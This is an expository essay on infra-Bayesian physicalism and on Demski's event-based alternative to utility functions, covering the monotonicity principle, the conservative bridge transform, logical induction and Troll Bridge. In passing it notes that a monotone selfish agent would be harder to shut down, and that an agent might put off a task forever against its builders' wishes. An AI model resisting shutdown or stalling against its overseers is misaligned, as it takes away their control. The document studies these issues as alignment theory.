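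The proposal's comparison ignores the side effects of training, including any harm in the programs that the Simulator runs, such as a detailed simulation of a person in pain. Kosoy hopes that a Learner cut off from the outside world will produce nothing dangerous, and that the finished agent could make itself safer later. The proposal also assumes that any program that eventually halts will run quickly once the agent has enough computing power, and it gives no guarantees about programs that never halt. Kosoy has not presented an algorithm that meets the definition, and she leaves open how fast ε should shrink. She expects that with any such algorithm, as with the original bridge transform, the agent could never become confident that a program isn't running.

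## Values defined over running programs

A Cartesian agent's loss assigns numbers to its own actions and observations. The robot on the table can dislike dark frames, but it can't care about a person in the next room whom its camera never shows. A physicalist agent's loss is a function

$$L : \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma \to \mathbb{R}$$

on the pairs (*y*, α), so it depends on what programs output and on which facts about their outputs are manifest. If one program calculates how the person's brain responds to an injury, the robot's loss can depend on whether the universe runs that program, even if nobody is watching.

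### A thing and its simulation

A loss defined on physical states would require bridge rules again, so an agent that wants paperclips must first pick a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition. It then wants the universe to run the calculations by which that model produces a world full of paperclips. Kosoy gave Filan other examples. A selfish agent might want the universe to run the agent's source code with the inputs it would receive from a warm bath and good food. A less selfish one might care about programs that represent other people, or about one large program that represents a whole society.

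This approach commits the agent to computationalism, the view that what matters is which computations run, regardless of what they run on. A detailed enough simulation of a paperclip is then as good as a paperclip. Filan asked about a quantum world containing a simulation of a classical one, and a classical world containing a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent's loss can't really distinguish them. The agent also can't want sofas if the world is quantum and chairs if it is classical. She said that one can find this objectionable, or liberating because nobody has to worry about whether we live in a simulation. This kind of loss cannot express a preference for real forests over simulated ones.

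### A selfish robot

A selfish agent starts with an ordinary loss *L*(*d*) on complete records *d* of a life of fixed length. Kosoy and Appel convert it into a loss on pairs (*y*, α) by looking at which parts of such records the universe has run. Let $X_{y,\alpha}$ contain every history *h* followed by an action *a* such that the agent could have lived through *h* (in the sense of the fair condition) and its program outputs *a* after *h* in every universe in α. The new loss is

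$$L_{\text{self}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{ha \,\in\, X_{y,\alpha}} \;\; \max_{d \text{ that begins with } ha} L(d)$$

For each partial record, the formula assumes the worst possible continuation. It then picks the partial record with the lowest result.

Suppose the robot acts three times and sees a frame after each of the first two actions, and its loss is the number of dark frames.

| What the universe runs | Loss |
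|---|---|
| One robot that sees a bright frame and then a dark one | 1 |
| One robot that sees a bright frame, acts, and is then destroyed | 1 |
| One robot that is destroyed after its first action | 2 |
| One robot that sees two dark frames and another that sees two bright frames | 0 |

The first row matches the ordinary loss, as it should when one robot lives its full life. In the second and third rows, the frames the robot never sees count as dark, so no way of surviving is worse than being destroyed. In the last row, only the luckier robot counts. Kosoy and Appel call the formula somewhat arbitrary, but any other loss for a selfish agent in the original theory must treat death and copies in much the same way.

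A small addition covers things the agent doesn't observe, such as whether a second lamp is on behind the robot. The loss now depends on records that include these hidden states. Another program calculates each new state from the previous state, the robot's action and an outside event. A record counts only if the universe runs both the robot's program and this program, with the results in the record.

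### Gliders and diamonds

Some agents care about things unconnected to themselves. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at the same time. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted by one cell diagonally. Suppose an agent wants gliders to complete this cycle.

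The relevant programs take a block of cells and calculate the state of the central cell *t* steps later. One step requires a block of 3 × 3 cells, and *t* steps require a block with 2*t* + 1 cells on each side. Kosoy and Appel count a finite piece of the grid's history as real if it meets two conditions:

1. If the piece includes a cell at some step, it also includes all the earlier cells that determine that cell's state.
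2. In every computational universe in α, the programs give exactly the states that the piece records.

For example, a glider fits in a block of 3 × 3 cells. To include this block at step 4, the piece must include 5 × 5 cells at step 3, 7 × 7 at step 2, 9 × 9 at step 1 and 11 × 11 at the start, for a total of 285 cells. The second condition requires that the physical world determine how these cells evolve, for instance because somebody runs the Game of Life on a laptop. The loss then has the same form as before. The agent assumes the worst about the rest of the grid's history and takes the piece that gives the lowest result.

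Under this definition, an agent that wants many gliders oddly values running one glider's journey as much as running the same journey a thousand times. This is the glider version of the claim that the number of identical copies doesn't matter. It follows because the programs take a pattern of cells as input but not its position, so if one piece counts as real, so does a larger piece that contains the same pattern in several distant places.

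Kosoy and Appel extend the construction to an agent that wants diamond, because a theory of physics is mathematically similar to the Game of Life in having a state and a rule for how the state changes. The designer must first choose a theory that defines diamond. Everyday physics can define it by its hardness and chemical behaviour, and quantum mechanics by its molecular structure. These definitions might pick out the same material in our universe but different materials in another, and Kosoy and Appel don't think either is the right one. Under the chosen theory, a history containing diamond counts as real when the universe runs the calculation that leads from the starting conditions to that diamond. If the theory leaves some events open, the agent can be totally uncertain about them. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human preferences are similar to a wish for diamond, because people value things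 defined by an implicit "theory of people" in their brains.

Kosoy and Appel could not extend the construction to stochastic theories, which give only probabilities for what happens next, and left this as an open problem. A piece of history counts as real when programs output exactly the states it records. If a theory gives an atom a 50% chance of decaying within an hour, no program outputs "decayed" as the one correct next state.

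### Why running more programs never hurts

The original bridge transform severely restricts the choice of these losses, because an agent using it can never establish that a program isn't running. Kosoy told Filan that, for all a physicalist agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields could encode many suffering people.

This result follows directly from the definition of the transform. Suppose a contribution in Br(Θ) puts some weight on a triple (*y*, α, *x*), and we move that weight to (*y*, α′, *x*), where α′ is a smaller set that still contains *y*, so that more facts are manifest. The truth condition still holds because *y* is in α′. The swap condition also holds, because any swap that lands inside α′ also lands inside α. Each swap therefore preserves at most as much weight as before, and Θ contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. The new contribution therefore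 also belongs to Br(Θ), which means that whatever the agent believes about which programs are running, it must also allow that more of them are.

The agent judges by the worst case, so Murphy can always add running programs if doing so raises the loss. Kosoy and Appel prove that the expected loss of a transformed belief stays the same if *L* is replaced by

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha) = \max_{\alpha' \subseteq \alpha,\; y \in \alpha'} L(y,\alpha')$$

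which is the highest loss that could result from making further facts manifest. This function can never increase when more programs run. They therefore require every loss to have this property from the start, and call the requirement the monotonicity principle.

Suppose a program simulates a person in pain and outputs 0 or 1, and the robot is totally uncertain about the output. The robot's designer sets the loss to 1 if the universe runs the program and 0 if it doesn't. The lamp copies the program's output when a switch is on and ignores the program when the switch is off. If the robot turns the switch on, the program is certainly running, so the loss is 1. If the robot leaves the switch off, the program might be running anyway, so the worst-case loss is still 1 and the robot has no reason to spare the person.

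### The red room and the green room

Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Let *R* be the program that calculates its action on seeing the red room, and *G* the corresponding program for the green room. Ignoring cases where the physical world settles a program's output only partly, the universe can run neither program, either one, or both. The monotonicity principle then requires

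$$L(\alpha_\varnothing) \ge L(\alpha_R), \quad L(\alpha_\varnothing) \ge L(\alpha_G), \quad L(\alpha_R) \ge L(\alpha_{RG}), \quad L(\alpha_G) \ge L(\alpha_{RG})$$

where the subscripts list the programs that run. Experiencing neither room must be the worst case, and experiencing both must be the best. The agent can still prefer red to green or green to red, because no inequality compares those two.

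A designer could ignore the principle and build an agent that would rather have no experience at all than be in the red room. The table shows the resulting losses.

| Programs that run | Loss the designer intended | Loss that governs the agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| *R* only | 1 | 1 |
| *G* only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last column, the agent does equally badly with the red room and without it, whether or not it sees the green room. The worst-case rule therefore makes an agent with a strong aversion to the red room indifferent to it.

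A physicalist agent of the original kind must regard the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome. It can never object to the creation of a separate world that has no effect on this one, however miserable its inhabitants. If the agent is selfish, its own death is the worst outcome, and extra copies of it never make the outcome worse. Kosoy and Appel noted that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. Losses can also depend on the true outputs of programs, but in Kosoy's view this makes little difference.

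### People who would rather have nothing

People have preferences that violate the principle. Many would choose a painless death over a life of torture, and most think it would be bad to create a world that contains only suffering. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called this apparent conflict the strongest objection to it. She wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

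In 2021, she and Appel listed four possible replies, roughly from most to least plausible. The first was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Evolution did not require us to be, and people took centuries to stop regarding minds as metaphysically special. A theory of human preferences might then have to describe Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe, with an added rule for which of several copies a person expects to be. A commenter later suggested, with little confidence, that our ancestors needed to avoid certain harms almost no matter what, so they evolved aversions strong enough to outweigh even the wish to exist. Both accounts might explain where the preference comes from, but neither shows that it is a mistake. An AI that is supposed to serve people would still need a way to represent it.

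The second reply is that something is wrong with the mathematics. Kosoy and Appel considered an easy fix: keeping only the maximal points of the bridge transform, those with the fewest manifest facts. They rejected it because it conflicts with the rule that a more detailed description can only narrow down what is possible, and they expected this conflict to damage the agent's ability to learn.

Kosoy and Appel's third reply is that an agent has never died before, so if it is open-minded, it should give some probability to surviving death in some form. Suppose torture has a loss of 0.9, true death has a loss of 1 and an afterlife has a loss of 0.2. If the agent thinks an afterlife has a 50% chance, dying has an expected loss of 0.6, and the agent prefers it to torture. They say that similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents. However, this makes the preference depend on a belief that many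 people don't hold. Someone who is sure that death is final can still prefer it to torture, but the reply attributes to them a doubt they say they don't have.

The last reply was to accept the consequences and say that people ought to obey the principle. Few readers are likely to find this attractive, since it would mean nobody has a reason to prevent a world of pure misery if the alternative is no world.

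Giving up physicalism might not avoid the problem either. One critic has argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism, with some reasonable extra assumptions, also leads to the monotonicity principle, and considers this a significant flaw in the whole approach.

### Keeping the fewest manifest facts

Kosoy eventually returned to the fix that she and Appel had called cheap. In 2025, Marcus Ogren published a worked-out version and credited her with all of the mathematics. It begins with a definition of the beliefs that a physicalist agent may hold about programs, without mentioning physical states. A computationalist hypothesis is a supracontribution Ψ over pairs (*y*, α) that meets two conditions:

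- $\operatorname{supp}\Psi \subseteq \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$
- For every contribution θ in Ψ and every function $s : \Gamma \to \Gamma$, the contribution $\theta^s$ is also in Ψ, where

$$\theta^s(y',\alpha) = \begin{cases} \sum_{y \,:\, s(y)=y'} \theta(y,\alpha) & \text{if } y' \in \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } y' \notin \alpha \end{cases}$$

The truth and swap conditions now apply to the belief itself. Suppose there are three computational universes, numbered 1 to 3, and the agent considers it possible that universe 1 is correct while the physical world is consistent with all three. The agent must then consider the same possible with universe 2 or universe 3 as the correct one. But neither condition requires the agent to consider it possible that further programs are running, so a computationalist hypothesis can rule this out.

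The conservative bridge transform produces such a hypothesis from a belief Θ about programs and physical states:

1. Apply the original bridge transform to get Br(Θ).
2. Keep only its maximal contributions. A contribution is maximal if no other in Br(Θ) can be made from it by adding weight or by moving weight from a set α to a larger one, which would mean fewer manifest facts.
3. Apply every possible swap *s* to these contributions, delete any weight that lands outside α, and include the results.
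4. Add all weighted averages, limit points and smaller contributions, so that the result is a supracontribution.
5. Discard the physical states, as before.

The third step is necessary because the maximal contributions alone might violate the swap condition. Ogren proves that the procedure always gives a computationalist hypothesis and that it can produce every computationalist hypothesis, including ones under which certain programs are definitely not running. Applying the transform to a computationalist hypothesis returns the same hypothesis, so the new transform is idempotent like the old one.

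The new transform gives the intended result in the example of the robot and the switch. The table also includes a program that the robot wants to run, with a loss of 0 if the universe runs it and 1 if it doesn't.

| Robot's attitude to the program | Lamp | Worst-case loss, original transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it not to run | Copies the output | 1 | 1 |
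| Wants it not to run | Ignores the output | 1 | 0 |
| Wants it to run | Copies the output | 0 | 0 |
| Wants it to run | Ignores the output | 1 | 1 |

Only the second row changes. When the lamp ignores the program and the robot's belief mentions nothing else that could depend on it, the conservative transform treats the program as not running. The robot now has a reason to leave the switch off. The new version also permits other rules for selfish agents, such as letting the worst-off copy determine the loss, whereas in the original theory the best-off copy determined it.

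The new hypotheses still have several desirable properties. Averaging two of them by prior weight gives another computationalist hypothesis. They also rule out some confused beliefs. Suppose a hypothesis implies that the universe runs program *A* exactly when program *B*, which can output only 0 or 1, outputs 0. Whether *A* runs then shows what *B* outputs, and Ogren proves that any such hypothesis must also imply that the universe runs *B*. He regards results like this as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

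### A vaguer belief that rules out more

In the original theory, making a belief more informative could only remove possibilities from the transformed belief. Ogren gives an example in which the conservative transform breaks this rule. The example has two computational universes, 1 and 2, and one possible physical state.

Suppose the agent is totally uncertain about which computational universe is correct. The single physical state is compatible with both, so the physical world may leave both open. The conservative transform keeps only the possibilities with the fewest manifest facts, which are (1, {1, 2}) and (2, {1, 2}). If the agent then learns that universe 1 is correct, its belief no longer allows universe 2. A swap from 1 to 2 would contradict that belief, so α can only be {1}. The conservative transform now gives (1, {1}), in which the output is manifest.

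The more informative belief therefore allows a possibility that the vaguer belief excluded. Under the original transform, the totally uncertain agent also allowed (1, {1}), so learning more only narrowed the options. In Ogren's reading, the original transform turns total ignorance into a belief that allows every combination of programs and physics, while the conservative one turns it into a confident belief that programs and physics are unrelated.

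This example is slightly artificial because nothing physical changes when the agent learns the output. A real agent would usually have to calculate the output, and then something physical would depend on it. But the same problem can occur when the agent learns about physics. Suppose the lamp doesn't depend on the program that simulates a person in pain, but a fan in the next room turns exactly when the program outputs 1. A hypothesis that describes only the lamp is accurate but incomplete. Under the conservative transform, it implies that the program isn't running and gives a loss of 0. If the hypothesis also describes the fan, it implies that the program is certainly running and gives a loss of 1.

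Both hypotheses are true, but the second refutes a guarantee given by the first. For any agent that wants some programs not to run, the conservative transform therefore loses the guarantee that justified judging by the worst case. It also weakens the incentive to learn. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent keeps looking for more detailed hypotheses because it can use them to reduce its loss. Extra detail never raises a policy's calculated loss under the original transform, but it can under the conservative one.

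An agent with a varied prior can recover some caution. If the robot gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis with only the lamp and 0.1 to the one with the fan, its expected loss is 0.1, which is enough reason to unplug the fan's computer. People treat possible hidden suffering similarly, taking seriously the mechanisms they have some reason to suspect and ignoring the rest. But a varied prior only helps with details that at least one hypothesis includes, and partial hypotheses were supposed to protect agents from details that none of their hypotheses describe.

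Under the monotonicity principle, running a program as an experiment could never in itself do harm. If some programs are harmful to run, an agent that learns by running programs may also have to avoid experiments it needs in order to learn. Ogren suggests that it might be necessary to make the agent indifferent to what happens on one trusted computer. That would let it experiment freely again, but it would also permit the simulated suffering that the repair was meant to let it avoid.

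For an agent meant to act on human values, the fix still seems worth adopting despite its drawbacks. A theory that cannot represent the wish that someone not suffer is unsuitable for that purpose, however good its other guarantees. The argument against the fix depends on Kosoy and Appel's expectation in 2021 that it would damage learning, which nobody has yet confirmed or refuted. Neither version has a regret bound, so the fix does not give up any proven learning result. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism. He also proposes looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy, which might show that the conservative version is right or lead to a better one.

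## The view that beliefs and values belong to each agent's standpoint

A physicalist agent's loss is a function on complete descriptions of program outputs and manifest facts. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), which predates infra-Bayesian physicalism, argues that a rational agent doesn't need complete descriptions of anything. It can have beliefs about whatever events it is able to think about, and value those events directly, as long as its probabilities and values are consistent with each other. Demski uses utility, which is loss with the sign reversed, so higher numbers are better in the examples that follow.

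Demski argues against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, its preferences assign a number to each configuration, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired precision. If an agent values beauty, its utility function must therefore detect beauty from a description of quarks. Demski instead starts from the agent, which infers both chairs and quarks from its experience. It can therefore have beliefs and preferences about chairs without first translating them into quarks.

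### Savage's states, acts and consequences

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the classic theory that Demski and others want to replace. Savage uses a set *S* of states, which the agent doesn't control, and a set *C* of consequences. An act is a function that gives a consequence for every state. If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there are probabilities *P* for states and utilities *u* for consequences such that the agent prefers act *f* to act *g*, or is indifferent, exactly when

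$$\sum_{s \in S} P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_{s \in S} P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

The axioms require preferences among all functions from states to consequences. Suppose the lamp is to the left or right of the robot, and the only consequences are a bright frame and a dark one. Two of the four possible functions might correspond to movements the robot can make. Another gives a bright frame wherever the lamp is, and the robot must rank it even though no movement can produce that result.

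*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) sets two requirements for a decision theory for agents that regard themselves as part of nature. "Richness" means that the theory covers every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself. "Austerity" means that the theory never requires the agent to evaluate anything the agent considers impossible. Savage's theory lacks richness because the agent has probabilities for states but none for its own acts, and it lacks austerity because of acts like the one above. A commenter replied that one can get richness by stretching the definitions of "state" and "act", which seems right, but this doesn't remove the impossible acts.

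The economist Franz Dietrich describes another problem, which he says is widely recognized. Savage's outcomes are supposed to capture everything that matters to the agent, and his states everything that influences those outcomes. Real agents rarely have such complete descriptions, because their concepts change.

### The averaging rule

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed the alternative in the 1960s. It has a single collection of events, closed under "and", "or" and "not" (a Boolean algebra). "It is raining" and "I will run the left motor" are both events. Each event *A* except the impossible one has a probability *P*(*A*) above zero and a value *U*(*A*). If *A* and *B* cannot both happen,

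$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose the robot gives a bright frame a probability of 0.8 and a value of 5. It then realizes that the lamp might be hot enough to damage its camera, a possibility it had never considered. It now gives a bright frame from a cool lamp a probability of 0.7 and a value of 6.

| Event | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bright frame | 0.8 | 5 |
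| Bright frame, cool lamp | 0.7 | 6 |
| Bright frame, hot lamp | 0.1 | −2 |

The averaging rule determines the last row, because (0.8 × 5 − 0.7 × 6)/0.1 = −2. If −2 seems wrong to the robot, it has to revise one of the other numbers. The robot didn't need to know about heat to value a bright frame, and it can keep dividing events in this way. The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms assume that every event can be divided further, so no event describes the world completely. Demski concludes that an agent doesn't need to believe in "worlds".

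Actions are also events in this framework. According to *Coherent Care*, the agent chooses between events that it can make true, whereas Savage's agent chooses between functions that it can apply to the world. The framework allows different decision rules. Evidential decision theorists pick the action with the highest *U*, and causal theorists can adjust the probabilities to count only an action's effects. An agent also needs some account of which events it can make true. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann proposes that an agent regards something as under her control if her probabilities for it follow its desirability.

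A commenter tested the richness requirement with a puzzle. On each of seven days, an agent picks one of two envelopes and then forgets the choice. On the first day, chance decides which envelope holds $100. On every later day, the money is in the envelope the agent didn't pick the day before. Without memory or a coin to toss, the agent picks the same envelope every day, so it can win only on the first day and averages $50 for the week. If it believed each day that the money was equally likely to be in either envelope, whichever it picked, it would expect $350 for the week. The commenter concluded that "the money is in envelope 1 today" isn't a proper event. Herrmann and colleagues replied that "today" needs a precise meaning, and that their framework represents an agent's beliefs whether or not they are accurate.

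Their framework seems to allow a better answer. The agent can believe that today's envelope 1 holds the money with probability 1/14 if it picks envelope 1, and with probability 13/14 if it picks envelope 2. Either pick is then worth about $7 a day, or $50 a week, which is correct. Savage's agent cannot use "where the money is today" as a state, because that location depends on what the agent does.

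Austerity is a disadvantage for agents that plan in advance. The infra-Bayesian agent pays the counterfactual mugger because it still counts the branch in which the coin landed tails. Under a strict form of austerity, the agent would drop that branch as soon as it saw heads. When a commenter said that austerity fits oddly with counterfactuals in general, Herrmann and colleagues suggested that much talk about what might have been is really about the future. "I should have entered the other room" can mean that the other room is the better choice next time. Another commenter then raised counterfactual mugging. The suggestion works for repeated choices but gives no reason to pay a mugger who appears only once.

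### A market in mathematical sentences

The Jeffrey-Bolker rules still assume unlimited reasoning, because they require *B* to be at least as probable as *A* whenever *A* implies *B*. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Demski therefore prefers to base his position on *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them.

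"Logical Induction" describes a market in which every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow process publishes more theorems every day. The traders are programs, and the time they take to choose a strategy on day *n* can grow only polynomially with *n*. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

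For example, suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 5 cents for each new *n*. A trader that bought one share for each digit would spend $50 on 1,000 digits and eventually collect about $100, and its profits would keep growing. At 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling. So the price must approach 10 cents, unless an efficient program can predict the digits. A physicalist agent, by contrast, cannot give a digit precise odds while leaving open whether the universe computes it.

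The market also has to price sentences about itself. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, traders can profit by buying, and otherwise they can profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The algorithm that sets the prices relies on this when it combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and finds prices at which that trader makes no trades. The resulting reasoner develops accurate beliefs about its current beliefs and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.

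Demski uses this market to replace the utility function. Let *X* be a number between 0 and 1 that some formula defines, even if nobody has calculated it. Garrabrant and colleagues define its expected value, using *k* steps, as

$$E_k(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{k}\, P\!\left(X > \tfrac{i}{k}\right)$$

If *k* is 4 and the prices of "*X* is above 0", "above 1/4", "above 1/2" and "above 3/4" are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected value of *X* is their average, 2.4/4 = 0.6. An agent can treat *X* as its utility and choose the action that makes *X*'s expected value highest, without having to calculate *X* itself. Its expectations can also change through thinking alone, as when somebody sleeps on a decision and wakes up with a firmer view but no new evidence. Demski considers this a better model of how people work out what they value than a fixed utility function.

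Garrabrant and colleagues list serious limitations of their algorithm. It uses computing power inefficiently, its good properties appear only in the long run, and it doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses the last problem with a theory for agents that face decisions repeatedly, including bets on the digits of π and games against agents that can predict them.

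Kosoy has questioned the market criterion, asking Demski why an agent should care about traders who could exploit its beliefs if nobody in its environment can make those trades. In her view, standards for beliefs should follow from standards for decisions. Demski agreed that this was a weakness but was impressed by how much follows from the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that versions of ten other properties proposed for good mathematical reasoning follow.

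Kosoy also thinks an ordinary update can explain a change of mind that comes from thinking. If an agent runs programs and updates on their outputs, its beliefs about the physical world will appear to shift without physical evidence. Demski accepted that one can model such an agent this way, but he wanted a general account of rational shifts that doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent. He suspected that a broader theory could combine the two approaches, perhaps through a market with separate buying and selling prices, much like Walley's interpretation of imprecise beliefs. Neither had such a theory at the time.

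### A button with no deadline

Demski's argument against computable utility uses the procrastination paradox. An agent can press a button on any day. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. Waiting one more day does no harm, but if the agent always waits, its utility is −10.

Each possible world can be written as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. Suppose a program could calculate the utility of any string to within one point. Given the string of all zeros, it must stop after reading some finite number of digits, *N*, and output about −10. But it would give the same output for a string whose first 1 comes just after digit *N*, where the correct utility is 10. So no program can calculate this utility from a complete world, although the goal is easy to state.

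An agent that values events can still work with it. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. Its expected utility is then 0. The chance that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3 after one day without a press, 1/9 after three days and 1/1,025 after ten. Expected utility falls to about −3.3, −7.8 and −10. Each of these numbers is easy to calculate. (An agent with these beliefs would press the button at once, since that guarantees 10.)

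Kosoy replied that the example works only because Demski chose convenient probabilities. Suppose instead that coin flips select a random computer program, and somebody presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. The probability of a press by any given day is computable, because one can run all the programs that could have halted by then. But the probability that anybody *ever* presses the button is Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can calculate to arbitrary precision. The agent can't compute its expected utility even on the first day, so replacing worlds with events doesn't solve the problem in general.

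She also doubts that a theory of rationality should accommodate such goals. She leans toward finitism or constructivism, whose proponents are wary of claims about completed infinities, and is sceptical of utility functions that depend on whether something happens at *some* time in an endless future. These goals may also leave an agent with no best plan. If pressing the button on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n* and never pressing it is worth −10, pressing on any given day is worse than pressing a day later. A goal that discounts the future has neither problem. If a press on day *n* is worth 10 × 0.99ⁿ and never pressing is worth 0, a program that has read 688 zeros can compute that the utility is below 0.01.

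Demski answers that people might have goals of this kind, and that a theory for AI alignment shouldn't exclude them in advance. He thinks of a person's values as the endpoint of philosophical reflection that may never finish, so there may be no program that can compute them. Where no best plan exists, he would settle for a limit on the agent's mistakes. Kosoy trusts a general theory of rationality more than any detailed claim about human values, and would try to describe those values within the theory's limits. She can also imagine that people's values are more or less fixed, and that their philosophical deliberation is largely a show put on for strategic reasons.

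Logical induction only partly solves the paradox. When a program never halts but the axioms can't prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of "it halts" stays above zero forever, although the reasoner stops expecting it to halt within any computable time limit. An agent may likewise keep believing that it will eventually press the button. If each delay also brings some real benefit, Demski concedes that the agent could put off pressing forever while its beliefs remained coherent. He counts this as a possible alignment problem, because the people who built the agent might object strongly. In the pure version, where delay brings no benefit, he argues informally that the agent does press the button. The agent approaches certainty that pressing today would succeed, but it always sees some chance that it will never press if it waits, so pressing eventually looks better. Kosoy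 said she would like to see a rigorous theorem.

The button example is a weak reason to give up utility functions, since a discounted goal captures most of what people want when they want something done. But Demski's other claims don't depend on it. He later wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy by combining three separate points: that beliefs can be about events, that values can also be about events, and that some sensible values are uncomputable. Someone who accepts Kosoy's finitism can still accept the first two.

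### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents an example, due to Sam Eisenstat, of how an agent's beliefs about its own reasoning can go wrong. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, and staying put has a utility of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10. In the first version, the bad reason is an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which the agent reasons with. The agent searches for proofs of the form "if I cross, my utility is 10" and takes the action with the best utility it can prove.

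The argument uses Löb's theorem. If the axioms prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", they also prove the claim itself. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I cross, and suppose there is a proof that crossing gives −10.
2. I cross only if I have also proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.
3. The axioms then prove two different utilities for the same action, so they are inconsistent.
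4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does give −10.
5. So if "crossing gives −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent can also prove that staying gives 0, so it stays. But if the axioms are consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the bridge was safe.

Refusing to cross is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. An agent that weighs risks has the same problem, even though it should cross if it sees only a 1% chance of an inconsistency, since crossing would then have an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, an action with zero probability has no value, so designers add a "chicken rule" that makes the agent take any action it is certain it won't take. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because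 of this rule. If the agent could prove that crossing gives −10, it would cross only because of the rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing is bad, so the agent refuses even if the explosion would lower its score by only a millionth of a point.

According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent based on logical induction that faces the bridge repeatedly might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. The post omits the derivation. One critic objected that an agent with limited computing power might not have seen the proof, and that if "provable" means only "provable by this agent's search", Löb's theorem no longer applies in its usual form. Another reader found the agent's reasoning sane, since an agent that crosses would have to be inconsistent. The reply compared the bridge to chess, where a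 player has to work out what follows from a move before dismissing it as one that only a madman would make.

A simple reinforcement learner doesn't use proofs, so the troll must count something else as a bad reason to cross, such as random exploration. If the learner starts out pessimistic, every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion, so it never learns that the bridge can be safe. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses by choice and gains 10 every time. Its success depends on its first estimate, whereas the agent that uses proofs ends up refusing to cross regardless.

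Demski once named Troll Bridge as a problem that infra-Bayesianism doesn't address, because an infra-Bayesian agent need not "respect logic", that is, be certain of what it can prove. Kosoy asked for a specific case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly for this reason. Demski didn't have one, and said he wasn't claiming that such an agent is defective. He thought it quite plausible that it would discard any hypothesis that gave bad advice at the bridge and cross without trouble. But he thought we would then learn nothing about how a reasoner *should* think about the bridge, and he expects any highly capable learner to reason logically somewhere inside.

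This concedes Kosoy's practical point, since her theory is about guarantees on what agents do. Demski's question matters more for a physicalist agent, whose hypotheses are about the outputs of programs, including its own. Such an agent starts out completely uncertain about its own output, so every action keeps its full weight and the agent needs no chicken rule. But if it also learns by proving things about programs, it might prove something about itself. Kosoy suggested studying the bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of provability logic, and said she didn't know what would result.

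### What two agents would have to share

In a later review of Demski's essay, Kosoy agreed that an agent's goals have to survive changes in its theory of physics, but said that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework gives only a hint of how. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change the values of those propositions, and prove that the agent does well. She offered infra-Bayesian physicalism as evidence that an agent can keep a utility function, but acknowledged that the monotonicity principle is its main drawback.

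Kosoy had proposed another answer in 2020, in which an agent's values could come with their own rough model of the world, including for instance what counts as a person. Physics could then add more detailed hypotheses about the same things. Demski asked how this would work for somebody who values both what classical economics describes and what hippies care about. The two outlooks are largely about different things, so the person can't sensibly average them and has to work out how they fit together, possibly without ever finishing. Kosoy saw no reason for a mathematical theory of rationality to settle how they fit together, and thought an AI should simply learn how people's preferences change.

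Demski's framework allows for such a person, because an agent can add new events at any time and adjust its values to fit. The framework can also represent the wish that somebody not suffer, which the original version of physicalism cannot. An agent can have beliefs about lamps and about its own camera without first deriving either set of beliefs from the other.

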